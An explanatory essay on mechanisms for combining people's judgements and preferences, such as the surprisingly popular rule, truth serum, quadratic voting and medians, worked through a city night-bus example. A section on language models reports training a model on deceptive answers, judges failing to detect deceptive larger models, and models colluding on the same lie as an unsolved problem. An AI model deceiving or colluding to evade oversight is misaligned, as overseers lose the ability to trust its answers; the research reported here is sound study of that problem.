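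The rule works because an answer gets more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong. People who aren't sure whether it is right predict a vote somewhere in between, so on average they underestimate the vote for the right answer. The real answers about Philadelphia fit this explanation. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

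Suppose 60% of residents say the night bus will lose money, but residents on average expect 75% to say so. Some of those who disagree work nights and know there is demand. They also know that most people have seen only the empty streets. The system can identify "It will cover its costs" as the surprisingly popular answer without asking how sure anyone is, because 40% chose it and residents predicted only 25%.

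The guarantee applies to large groups of people who reason by Bayes' rule and know how common each answer would be in either case. Some departures from these conditions do little harm. The rule still works if people predict the vote only for the case they think more likely, and if many people just guess 50%, the result moves closer to a majority vote. But if the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the rule will choose the wrong answer that best fits that evidence. Questions with more than two options need a more complicated comparison, because more than one answer can be more popular than predicted. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) extends the idea to open-ended questions by asking people to predict the most common answers.

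### How well the rule has worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students judged statements about the 50 state capitals, and online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence data, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, but this last difference could be due to chance.

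The rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Every statement about capitals named the state's largest city, which is the kind of misleading question the rule handles well. For 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are that close to even, the rule nearly always gives the same answer as a majority vote. A city would have the same problem if residents had little idea what their neighbours thought.

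The art study shows how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a vote counts the same fact again for each person. The average professional had a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify an artwork as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

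### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The rule assumes that people answer both questions honestly, and the predictions are easy to manipulate. Suppose 40% of 1,000 residents say that the bus will cover its costs, and the average prediction is 45%. The forecast is "no". If 120 of the bus's supporters predict 0% instead of 45%, the average falls to 39.6% and the forecast changes to "yes", although nobody has changed their answer about the bus.

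Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments based on the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004. The serum is easiest to understand through a simpler method, peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's.

Suppose the city runs the bus for one night and asks riders whether they liked it. This example uses numbers from Witkowski and Parkes (2014), *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Everyone initially believes there is a 70% chance that the service is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. They also expect 80% of riders to like a good service and 10% to like a bad one. Ana liked her ride. By Bayes' rule, she now thinks that the service is 95% likely to be good and that another rider has a 76% chance of liking it. If she had disliked her ride, she would put another rider's chance of liking it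 at 34%.

Under peer prediction, the system does this calculation for her. It enters a 76% forecast that Ben liked the bus if she says she liked it, and a 34% forecast if she says she didn't. It then gives her a proper score based on Ben's answer. If Ben is honest, Ana does best to be honest too, because she believes the 76% forecast. Lying would lower her expected quadratic score by (0.76 − 0.34)² = 0.18.

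The drawback is that the system has to know everyone's starting beliefs. The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking people for predictions as well as answers. In a large group, each person's score is

log(x/ȳ) + [s log(y/s) + (1 − s) log((1 − y)/(1 − s))],

where x is the share of people who gave the same answer as this person and ȳ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, s is the share who said yes and y is the person's own prediction of it. The second part is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be surprisingly popular.

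If the service is good, 80% of riders will say they liked it, against an average prediction of 65%, so "liked it" earns log(0.80/0.65) = 0.21. If the service is bad, the figures are 10% and 37%, and "liked it" earns −1.30. Ana thinks that the service is 95% likely to be good, so she expects

0.95 × 0.21 − 0.05 × 1.30 ≈ 0.13

from telling the truth. By the same method, she expects −0.33 from lying.

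Ana benefits from answering honestly because her own ride affects what she expects of other people. She liked the bus, so she expects more people to like it than the crowd will predict, since the crowd includes riders who disliked it. The same reasoning applies to someone who disliked the bus. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

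The result holds only if people start with the same beliefs, differ only in what they have experienced since, and care only about their scores. *Collective Revelation* describes a mechanism that rewards honesty without needing to know the outcome and also adjusts for some experts being better informed. Such formulas are hard to explain to survey respondents, and Lehmann (2024) suggests in a review that simple, intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and use.

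### Small groups and coordinated answers

In small groups, the truth serum can reward lying. Witkowski and Parkes show that if only three people had ridden the bus, Ana would expect a score of −0.45 for honestly saying that she liked it and +0.30 for saying that she disliked it. The small-group formula adds an imaginary vote to each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so it counts a third of people as disliking the bus even if the others liked it. Ana expects the predicted share of dislikes to be only 24%, which makes "disliked it" look surprisingly popular. How large a group must be for honesty to score best depends on people's starting beliefs, which the city doesn't know.

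Their own version works for yes-or-no questions in groups of three or more. It takes Ben's prediction, moves it up if Ana says she liked the bus and down if she says she didn't, and scores the result as a forecast of Chloe's answer. Ana expects 0.79 from this part of the score if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

Coordination is harder to prevent. If all riders agree to say that they liked the bus, peer prediction enters a 76% forecast for each of them, and every forecast comes true. Each rider then gets a quadratic score of 0.94, compared with an average of 0.80 if everyone is honest. Under the truth serum, the scores in a large group always add up to zero, so coordinating neither raises nor lowers the riders' average score. A residents' association that tells its members what to write would therefore be a problem for both methods.

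### Voters who care about the decision

Like a scoring rule, the truth serum won't keep Ben honest if he cares more about stopping the bus than about his payment. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) replaces payments with the decision itself as the reward.

Suppose 20% of residents want the bus whatever it costs, 20% oppose it whatever it costs, and the other 60% are undecided and want it only if it will cover its costs. Before anyone sees any evidence, the bus is equally likely to cover its costs or lose money. If it would cover its costs, 45% of the undecided residents would find encouraging evidence, and if it would lose money, 15% would.

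An undecided resident with encouraging evidence then thinks there is a 75% chance that the bus would cover its costs, and one with discouraging evidence puts the chance at 39%. In a majority vote, the bus gets at most 20% + 0.45 × 60% = 47% and loses. Yet 80% of residents would want the bus if they knew that it would cover its costs.

Schoenebeck and Tao instead ask each person to choose one of four answers:

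- I definitely want the bus.
- I definitely don't want the bus.
- I am more inclined to want it than before.
- I am less inclined to want it than before.

Undecided people also predict what share of residents will give one of the two favourable answers ("definitely want" or "more inclined"). The system enters a prediction of 0% for everyone who definitely wants the bus and 100% for everyone who definitely doesn't, then takes the median. If more than half of residents definitely want the bus, or more than half definitely don't, that side wins. Otherwise, the bus runs if the share of favourable answers is higher than the median prediction.

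In this example, undecided people predict that 42% of answers will be favourable if their evidence was encouraging and 36% if it was discouraging. The median prediction is 36%. If the bus would cover its costs, 47% of answers are favourable, which is above the median prediction, and the city runs it. If the bus would lose money, 29% are favourable, which is below the median, and the city drops the plan.

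Definite supporters have no reason to lie, because the system already assigns them the answer and prediction that help the bus most. Definite opponents have no reason to lie either. Undecided people get the decision they would want if they knew the facts. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large population, even people who plan their lies together can't all gain more than a tiny amount. The method can respond to what people know because it requires only that honesty be best when others are honest. A strategyproof yes-or-no vote can't respond to stated confidence, since honesty must be best whatever others do.

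The method requires that there be only two options and that everyone know the starting odds, how often each kind of evidence turns up, and how many people are definite supporters, definite opponents or undecided. If people don't know the sizes of these three groups, no system that treats everyone alike can reliably find what the majority would want while keeping people honest. Supporters can then pose as undecided people with mixed evidence, making their answers look like those of a town where the bus would cover its costs. Schoenebeck and Tao have in mind a university department voting on a job candidate, where colleagues know each other's leanings. They have not tried the method on real voters, and a city's residents would know much less about one another.

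### Groups of language models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to groups of language models. A system can run the models on thousands of questions and measure how their answers correlate, so it doesn't have to ask them for predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the surprisingly popular rule does worse than a majority vote when it uses these measurements. In a simulation of four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

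For example, suppose two models are always right and two are guessing. On one question, the reliable models answer A and the guessers answer B. Because the reliable models always agree, the system uses each one's answer to predict that the other will answer A. It predicts 2.33 votes for A in total, but A gets only two, so B looks surprisingly popular and the rule penalises the reliable models for agreeing.

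Ai and colleagues reverse this by calculating the votes expected if each model had given the opposite answer. The expected vote for A falls to 1.67, so A wins. In the simulation, this inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time, close to the best possible 91.4%. On real data with GPT-4o and three smaller models, it was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. Estimating each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others and then applying a form of log-odds weights did at least as well. But when at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, those weights were right only 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for majority vote.

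These results don't show that the original rule fails with people. Ai and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, so the models had no shared bias towards one label for the rule to correct, and they did not ask the models to predict each other's answers. A city that consults both people and language models may need a different rule for each.

Peer prediction has had more success in training models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer:

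score = log(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − log(probability before).

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without telling it which were correct. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In separate tests, judges did worse than chance at telling honest models from deceptive ones when those models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

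This is encouraging for cases where nobody can check a model's answers, but only one of the four copies that supplied answers for the training was instructed to deceive. If most of them had told the same lie, each lie would have helped the expert predict the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when models share starting beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium in a large and varied group whose beliefs differ. Neither result rules out collusion, which they describe as a problem for further research.

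### What predictions can do for preferences

The surprisingly popular rule is unsuited to deciding between people's wishes. If 30% of residents want the bus and people had expected 20%, the city learns only that residents underestimated the demand. The other 70% still don't want the bus, and the 30% have not discovered a fact that the others missed.

It is less clear whether the rule works for moral questions, such as whether it would be unfair for a city to cut a daytime route. The rule works only if the right answer affects how many people give it. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for judgements of artistic merit and for legal disputes, but all the tests used questions with known answers, so they provide no evidence that a surprisingly popular moral view is more likely to be correct.

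The truth serum is more useful for preferences, because it can reward people for reporting their tastes honestly. If Chloe wants the bus, she has some reason to think that demand is higher than others expect, so "yes" should earn her the better score. This fails for people who know they are unusual. Suppose everyone knows that night workers make up 5% of the town and that only they want the bus. A night nurse learns nothing new about her neighbours from her own wish, so she expects exactly 5% to say yes, as everyone else does, and "yes" and "no" both earn her log(1) = 0. The truth serum gives her no reason to be honest, and she belongs to the kind of minority with strong preferences that is already outvoted under majority rule.

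A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much someone wants the bus. The city could ask about trade-offs, such as whether residents would give up an hour of library opening time for it, and score those answers too. But a resident who badly wants the bus would accept a score a few euros lower to exaggerate what she would give up, since she doesn't have to give up anything when she answers.

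## Charging for influence with votes and budgets

If the city thinks that strength of preference should count, it can make people's claims about it more informative by having them give something up to make those claims. Staking money on a forecast works similarly, but no outcome can show whether someone stated a preference accurately, so what they give up has to be enough on its own to discourage exaggeration.

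If the city counts only the residents who come to the town hall on a Tuesday evening, the inconvenience will keep most people who hardly care at home. But the nurse may be at work, while a retired opponent can attend easily. Casella and Sanchez point out that voting gives biased results when the burden of taking part is related to what people want. Charging everyone in the same currency, such as money, votes or credits, is fairer.

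### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² euros. One vote costs €1, two cost €4 and three cost €9. People can also buy fractions of a vote, and the side with more votes wins.

Suppose it is worth u euros to a person for their side to win, and they believe that each vote they buy raises its chance of winning by p. Their expected gain from buying v votes is

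p × u × v − v².

At any point, buying slightly more adds benefit at a rate of pu and cost at a rate of 2v. The person does best to stop where the two are equal, at

v = pu/2.

If everyone sees the same p, everyone buys votes in proportion to what they have at stake, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

Say the bus is worth €10 to Ana, while Ben would lose €3 and Chloe €4. A majority vote rejects the bus by two to one, although it would leave the three of them €3 better off in total. If they all believe that a vote changes the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, they buy these votes:

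| | Value of the bus | Votes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +€10 | 1 for | €1.00 |
| Ben | −€3 | 0.3 against | €0.09 |
| Chloe | −€4 | 0.4 against | €0.16 |

The bus wins by 1 vote to 0.7. Ana has no reason to exaggerate, because buying two votes instead of one would cost her another €3, while her better chance of winning would add only €2 to her expected gain.

The city doesn't have to keep the money. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) analyses a version in which each person's payment is split equally among everyone else. Ana then pays about 88 cents net, while Ben receives about 49 cents and Chloe about 39. That is far less than they lose from the bus, so the method picks the option with the higher total without fully compensating those who lose.

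Other pricing rules don't work as well. Suppose Ana's gain is only €5, so the bus would leave the three residents €2 worse off in total. A vote is then worth €1 to Ana, 60 cents to Ben and 80 cents to Chloe. At a flat price of 90 cents, only Ana buys votes, so the bus wins. If v votes cost v³ instead, someone with four times as much at stake buys only twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to value, because only then does the cost of the next vote rise by the same amount each time.

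### When voters see different chances of changing the result

The argument works only if everyone thinks a vote has the same chance of changing the result. If Ben thinks each vote changes the chance by 50 percentage points instead of 20, he buys 0.75 votes. The bus then loses by 1.15 to 1, although nobody feels differently about it.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, each person knows their own value and the distribution from which all values are independently drawn, but not anyone else's value. They show that voters' chances do differ, but prove that the resulting expected loss, compared with always choosing the side with more at stake, shrinks towards zero as the number of voters increases.

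The proof is harder when one side clearly has more at stake. Suppose residents gain from the bus on average. If nobody could overturn that result, a vote would have almost no chance of mattering and people would buy hardly any. One determined opponent could then buy the election cheaply. In equilibrium, people buy just enough votes that buying the election is worthwhile only for the most extreme opponents. An opponent that extreme buys about as many votes as everyone else combined and can stop a bus that most of the town wants. The chance that the town has such an opponent falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

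Weyl also considers what happens when people don't know how others feel overall. Someone who dislikes the bus has some reason to think others dislike it too. Supporters of the expected loser therefore see a closer contest than their opponents do, and buy more votes for each euro at stake. Weyl measures the resulting loss on a scale from 0% (every decision is right) to 100% (every decision is wrong). In his examples, the loss never exceeds 5% under quadratic voting, but is typically more than 10% under majority voting. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, the figures are 4% and 47%. Majority voting does better in some cases, such as when values are spread symmetrically around an average that nobody knows. Weyl describes these results as approximations and conjectures, not proofs.

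People may also misjudge their influence, and in a closely balanced vote this problem persists in large groups. If values follow a bell curve, Weyl's formula implies that quadratic voting loses its advantage over majority voting once the standard deviation of people's estimates is about three quarters of their average. This threshold assumes that the errors are unrelated to what people want. If a campaign convinced only the bus's opponents that the vote was very close, the result would be biased against the bus.

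### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

An older method doesn't require people to judge their influence at all. Everyone states what the bus is worth to them, and the city runs it if the total is positive. Each person then makes a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment:

payment = the best total the others could have had without this person − the others' total under the actual decision.

Without Ana, there would be no bus, and Ben and Chloe's total would be 0 instead of −3 − 4 = −7. Ana therefore pays €7, which leaves her €3 better off. Ben and Chloe pay nothing because neither changes the decision.

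This method is strategyproof if people care only about the decision and their own money. If Ana claimed that the bus was worth €100 to her, she would still pay €7. If it were worth only €5 to her and she claimed €10, she would get the bus but pay €2 more than it was worth to her. The earlier result that no strategyproof yes-or-no vote can respond to strength of preference applies only when nobody pays.

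But two people who cooperate can easily defeat the method. If Ben and Chloe each claim that the bus would cost them €20, the total is −€30 and the city drops the bus. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have stopped the bus. Casella and Sanchez also mention that people may go bankrupt, and that they may refuse to take part if the payments have to balance.

### Budgets instead of money

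Charging money also favours the rich. Suppose Ben is a wealthy taxi owner who would pay €15 to avoid a nuisance that Chloe would pay €3 to avoid. He buys 1.5 votes and stops the bus because he has more money to spare, not because he would suffer more.

The usual solution is to give every resident the same number of credits to spend across several issues, with v votes still costing v² credits. Suppose a nurse has 100 credits, and her stakes are 8 in the bus and 6 in better street lighting. She does best to cast eight votes on the bus and six on the lighting, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. In a simple model that Casella and Sanchez describe, the general formula is

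votes on an issue = √budget × stake in that issue ÷ √(sum of the squares of all the person's stakes).

This again assumes that people think every vote has the same chance of changing the result. Casella and Sanchez note that nobody has worked out the full theory for several issues at once.

Someone with half as much at stake in both issues would also cast eight votes on one and six on the other, so credits show which issues matter most to each person but not who has more at stake overall. Dividing each person's stakes by the square root of their summed squares puts people on a common scale, much as variance scaling does. A nurse who depends on the bus, the clinic and the street lighting gets no more influence than someone with a mild interest in all three.

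Storable votes are simpler. In the version for large elections, everyone has one regular vote on each issue and a single bonus vote to add to any issue they choose. Suppose ten residents are voting on four issues, including one on the bus. The four who want the bus all add their bonus votes there, so it gets eight votes. Only one of the six opponents cares enough to do the same, so the opponents cast seven votes and the bus runs. If two more opponents had used their bonus votes on it, the bus would have lost by nine to eight.

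The price of a bonus vote is the influence that a person could have had on something else. Casella and Sanchez give a formula for its benefit when people's values are independent and neither side of an issue tends to care more. Majority voting gives people more of what they want than tossing a coin does, and storable votes multiply that gain by

(K × average stake + average highest stake) ÷ ((K + 1) × average stake),

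where K is the number of issues. If there are four issues and stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average stake is 0.5 and each person's highest stake is 0.8 on average. The gain is then 12% larger.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proves the more ambitious result that limiting how often people can make each claim almost completely solves the problem of exaggeration if a city links enough similar decisions. In one example, two people face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each person's value for "yes" is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the aim is to choose the option with the higher total value, tossing a coin to break ties. If there were only one decision, everyone would claim to feel strongly. When many decisions are linked, each person must claim each of the four values exactly a quarter of the time.

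Suppose Ana's true values are 2 for the bus and 1 for the street lighting. If the other person is honest, a claim of 2 gets her a "yes" with probability 7/8, and a claim of 1 with probability 5/8. Telling the truth is worth

2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375,

whereas swapping the two claims is worth

2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125.

By lying, she would win more often on the issue she cares less about.

The quota forces some lies. In a set of eight decisions, Ana may claim a value of 2 only twice, even if she feels that strongly about three of them. Forced lies become a smaller share of all claims as the number of decisions grows. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the original paper set too tight a limit on the number of lies, but that its main theorem holds with a looser one.

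Linking decisions doesn't require money or comparing utilities between people, and groups that collude gain less as the number of decisions grows. But people's values have to be independent of one another, and the city must know how often each person feels strongly. If it applied the same quota to everyone, a nurse who depended on every service would have to call half of them unimportant. Storable votes and quadratic voting don't require the city to know how often each person feels strongly, although they achieve less in theory.

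### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested storable votes and quadratic voting on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that might appear on the state's November ballot. These concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important they considered each one.

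The cleaned data included 306 people who used storable votes and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. People in the second group could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with 1.2, two with 1.5 or one with 2, so concentrating on fewer propositions reduced their total influence. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

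Both methods gave the same results as majority voting on all four propositions. But each sample amounts to a single election, because people's choices on the four propositions depend on each other. The researchers therefore created 10,000 new electorates from each sample by drawing participants at random, with repeats allowed. They did this under four assumptions about how people use their votes, ranging from the choices they actually made to those that theory recommends. The table shows the averages. Welfare is 0% if coin flips decide every proposition and 100% if every proposition goes to the side with more points.

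| | Storable votes sample | Quadratic voting sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Share of elections with minority wins that had lower welfare than majority voting | 11% | 31% |

Both methods did better than majority voting on average, but none of the differences in average welfare was statistically significant. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because majority voting happened to leave little room for improvement in the quadratic voting sample. In the combined samples, welfare was 97% with quadratic voting, 94% with storable votes and 89% with majority voting. Minorities won at least once in 34% of elections with quadratic voting and 18% with storable votes. The two methods made things worse about equally often, in 13% and 14% of the elections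 where a minority won.

Many participants didn't vote as the theory recommends. In the quadratic voting group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although their points suggested that only 24% should have. When the simulations used people's actual choices, a larger share of minority wins lowered welfare (28% with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting). The researchers found that giving people regular votes as well improved quadratic voting, because it limited the effect of putting everything on one issue.

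People gave up nothing else to assign points, although they could give one proposition more points only by giving another fewer. Everyone had the same 100 points, so the study can't show whether the winners had more at stake in their lives overall.

### Surveys and newer trials

Quadratic voting can also be used in surveys, where the votes decide nothing. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about 3,200 registered US voters on ten policies. One group used a seven-point rating scale, another spent 100 credits on votes, and a third did both. People using credits revised their answers on 35% of the policies on average, compared with 8% for people using only the scale.

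Credits also distinguished between people whom the scale groups together. Among those who gave a policy the highest rating, 42% wanted information about how to take action on it. Among people who voted with credits, those who cast four or more votes for a policy were more likely to want this information than those who cast three.

But votes bought with credits may also show opinions that people don't hold. Surprisingly few people cast no votes on a policy, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some spent leftover credits on single votes on issues they were neutral about. People also liked the credits slightly less, rating the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the scale.

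Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared three methods using a representative sample of Americans. One group used a rating scale, another used the scale and also said how important each issue was to them, and a third used credits. Participants could then act, for example by donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The scale alone predicted these actions reasonably well. Adding the importance question improved the predictions, and credits improved them most consistently.

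This may be partly because loyal party supporters can rate every party issue as very important on a scale, but don't have enough credits to do the same when voting. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that some people find credits too demanding, and that two people who each cast three votes may not care equally. Asking people how important an issue is may be good enough for an ordinary opinion survey, but if the answers decide whether the bus runs, people have a reason to call everything important.

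Better information about residents' preferences may not change what politicians do. In a Brisbane pilot described in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias surveyed residents with either credits or a rating scale and sent councillors summaries of the results. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both cases, with slopes of 0.74 for credits and 0.71 for the scale. The city has only 27 councillors, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect, and some councillors may have had to vote with their party.

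The blockchain network Optimism used quadratic voting in its first funding round, then switched to averages and later to medians, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025).

### Splitting votes between people

Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but two people can buy five votes each for 25 credits apiece, or 50 in total. The quadratic price therefore rewards people for dividing a purchase of votes among themselves.

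Suppose a nurse cares only about the bus and her friend cares only about a park, and each has 100 credits. If they act separately, each casts ten votes on their own issue. If they agree to each spend 50 credits on the bus and 50 on the park, each issue gets 14.1 votes, 41% more, although neither person cares more than before.

People who want the same thing have a further reason to coordinate, because each person's votes benefit all the others. Ten people with equal stakes who maximise their joint gain will buy ten times as many votes as they would separately. Each would still prefer to let the other nine do the buying, so such agreements are fragile in a close contest. Weyl estimates that three to seven of the most extreme voters in California could distort a result if they kept their agreement and nobody expected it, but that it would take roughly a thousand if the public knew such a group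 probably existed and bought more votes in response.

The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that blocs gain more from quadratic voting than from ordinary voting, where a bloc can add little once all its members are sure to vote. A reader replied that collusion becomes more tempting when the price of extra votes rises faster, and that ordinary voting has the steepest price of all because nobody can buy a second vote. The reader is right about paying other people for their votes. If v votes cost v³, splitting ten votes evenly between two people would save 75% of the cost, compared with 50% under quadratic voting. But the post is right about people who already agree, because they can add to their side's total only if the rules let them buy more votes.

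Online, one person can pose as many. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes blockchain votes in which w tokens give √w votes, to limit the power of wealthy holders. Someone who splits the tokens between n accounts gets

n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes.

A person with 100 tokens therefore has ten votes with one account but 100 votes with 100 accounts. This is 100 times as many as someone with one token has, so the square root no longer limits the power of wealth. If a city gives every account its own credits, each false account adds another budget. Ten accounts then have ten times the influence of one, as they would in an ordinary election.

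Weyl estimates that fraud in California would take one or two dozen false identities to do harm if nobody expected it, and he thinks fraud on that scale would probably come to light. That seems optimistic for an online consultation that people can join with just an email address. RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes quadratic voting, describes stricter checks in *Quadratic Voting in New York City*. For a vote on spending in one district, the organisers checked registrants against the electoral roll and posted each of them a unique code. They couldn't find 20% of registrants on the roll. Some of these may have been real residents who had moved or weren't registered to vote, so strict checks can also exclude people with a stake in the decision.

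Another approach is to give less weight to coordinated support. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes a crowdfunding formula that accounts for connections between contributors, and shows how to adapt it to quadratic voting. This could weaken blocs, but the system would need data on who is connected to whom. It might also penalise neighbours who want the same bus simply because they live on the same street.

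### Who chooses the issues

People who spread one budget of credits across several issues can lose influence on one when somebody adds another. Suppose ten nurses care only about the night bus and cast 100 votes for it, while its opponents cast 80. The city then adds a proposal to charge for hospital parking, which matters as much to the nurses as the bus does and not at all to anyone else. Each nurse splits her credits evenly between the two issues and casts about seven votes on each, so the bus gets 71 votes and loses.

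An AI system that turned residents' comments into ballot questions could have this effect without anyone intending it. The city could reduce the risk by settling the list of issues before it knows who supports what, and by letting residents propose issues. It would still have to decide whether two closely related proposals count as one issue or two.

### What happens to unsure voters

Under quadratic voting, unsure people buy fewer votes, even though they don't have to report how sure they are. If each vote changes the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the nurse with an even chance of gaining €10 or losing €8 buys only 0.1 votes, while someone who is sure to gain €10 buys one vote. The number of votes she buys already reflects her doubt, so there is no need to give them less weight.

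Charging for votes discourages people from lying about what they want, but it does not correct honest overconfidence. People buy votes according to how sure they feel, which may not match how sure they ought to be. Suppose a neighbour has the same prospects as the nurse but is convinced that the bus will wake her baby. She buys 0.8 votes against it, and it takes eight nurses who recognise their own doubts to offset her votes.

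When people vote with a fixed budget of credits, doubt reduces a person's influence only on the issues they are less sure about than the rest. If doubt halves a newcomer's expected gain or loss on every issue, she casts the same votes as she would if certain. If she is unsure about everything except street lighting, she will spend most of her credits on street lighting.

The city also can't use the number of votes to distinguish the unsure nurse from a car owner who is certain the bus is worth €1 to him, so it still has to ask people separately how sure they are.

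## Rules that limit what overclaiming can achieve

Quadratic voting penalizes exaggeration, but a city can also choose a rule under which exaggeration achieves little or nothing. Such rules don't require payments or knowledge of later outcomes, so they suit both preferences and forecasts that nobody will ever check. But they also discard much of what honest people could tell the city about how strongly they feel or how much they know.

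### The median

Suppose the city asks how many night buses to run each week. Ben wants 30, Chloe wants 40 and Ana wants 50. If the city takes the average, honest answers give 40 buses. But Ben can get the 30 he wants by claiming to want none, because (0 + 40 + 50) ÷ 3 = 30.

Honest answers also give 40 if the city takes the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If Ben says 0, the answers are 0, 40 and 50, and the median is still 40. He can change the result only by naming a number above 40, which would move it further from what he wants. Likewise, Ana gains nothing by asking for 1,000 buses, and Chloe already has her ideal number. The median is therefore strategyproof here, and the same reasoning applies to any odd number of people. (With an even number, the city should decide beforehand whether to use the lower or upper middle answer.) Groups can't usefully coordinate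 their lies either, because any joint lie that helps one member hurts another.

This requires each person to have an ideal number and, on either side of it, to prefer numbers closer to it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A person can still mind having ten buses too many more than having ten too few. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns rules that must handle every possible ranking.

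The median can reward a false answer when people want all or nothing. Suppose Ana thinks that nobody could rely on a service with fewer than 50 buses, so anything less would waste money. If she can't have 50, she wants as few as possible. If she answers honestly, the result is 40 buses, but if she says 0, the answers are 0, 30 and 40, and the result is 30, which she prefers.

The city can also add fixed votes. With extra votes at 20 and 35, the median of the five numbers is 35, and lying still doesn't help because nobody can change the added votes. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule that uses only people's ideal values and treats everyone alike is a median with fixed votes of this kind, which he called phantom voters.

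### Why the weights have to be fixed

A median can give some people more weight than others. The city sorts the answers, adds up their weights from the lowest answer upwards, and picks the answer where the running total passes half of all the weight. If Ana has a weight of 3 and the others have 1 each, the result is 50 buses. Nobody gains by lying here either, as long as the weights don't depend on what people say.

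The Iranian Oil Consortium adopted a similar rule in 1954 to set Iran's yearly oil output. Each company's vote counted in proportion to its fixed share of the total output. The consortium chose the highest output for which companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that amount or more.

If the weights depend on stated confidence, everyone again has a reason to claim to be certain, as with a weighted average. Suppose "certain" again counts for three times as much as "unsure", and all three residents are unsure. If they all say so, the result is 40 buses. If Ben ticks "certain" instead, he has three fifths of the total weight and gets his 30 buses. If Ana does the same, the result returns to 40, and once Chloe joins them, the weights are equal and the city is back to an unweighted median.

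The city could instead base the weights on people's earlier forecasts, as long as it fixes the weights before asking the new question. People would then have no reason to misstate their confidence this time, although they might have misstated it in the earlier forecasts to gain weight.

### Combining probabilities

Medians can also combine probability judgements. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) develops rules for doing this when nobody can pay experts for accuracy, perhaps because the event is far in the future or a mistake could be catastrophic.

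For a yes-or-no question, one of these rules sets the combined probability at the highest percentage y for which at least y% of people gave an answer of y% or more. For example, Ana puts the chance that the night bus will cover its costs at 90%, while Ben and Chloe put it at 40%. All three gave at least 40%, but only Ana, a third of the group, gave more, so the result is 40%. It would still be 40% if Ben said 5% or Ana said 99%.

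If all three exaggerate to 99% confidence, the result falls only to 33%, the share of people who said "yes". Adding log-odds gave a 1% chance in the same situation. The rule also works with fixed weights, by counting shares of the total weight instead of shares of people. If Ana had half the weight, the result would be 50%.

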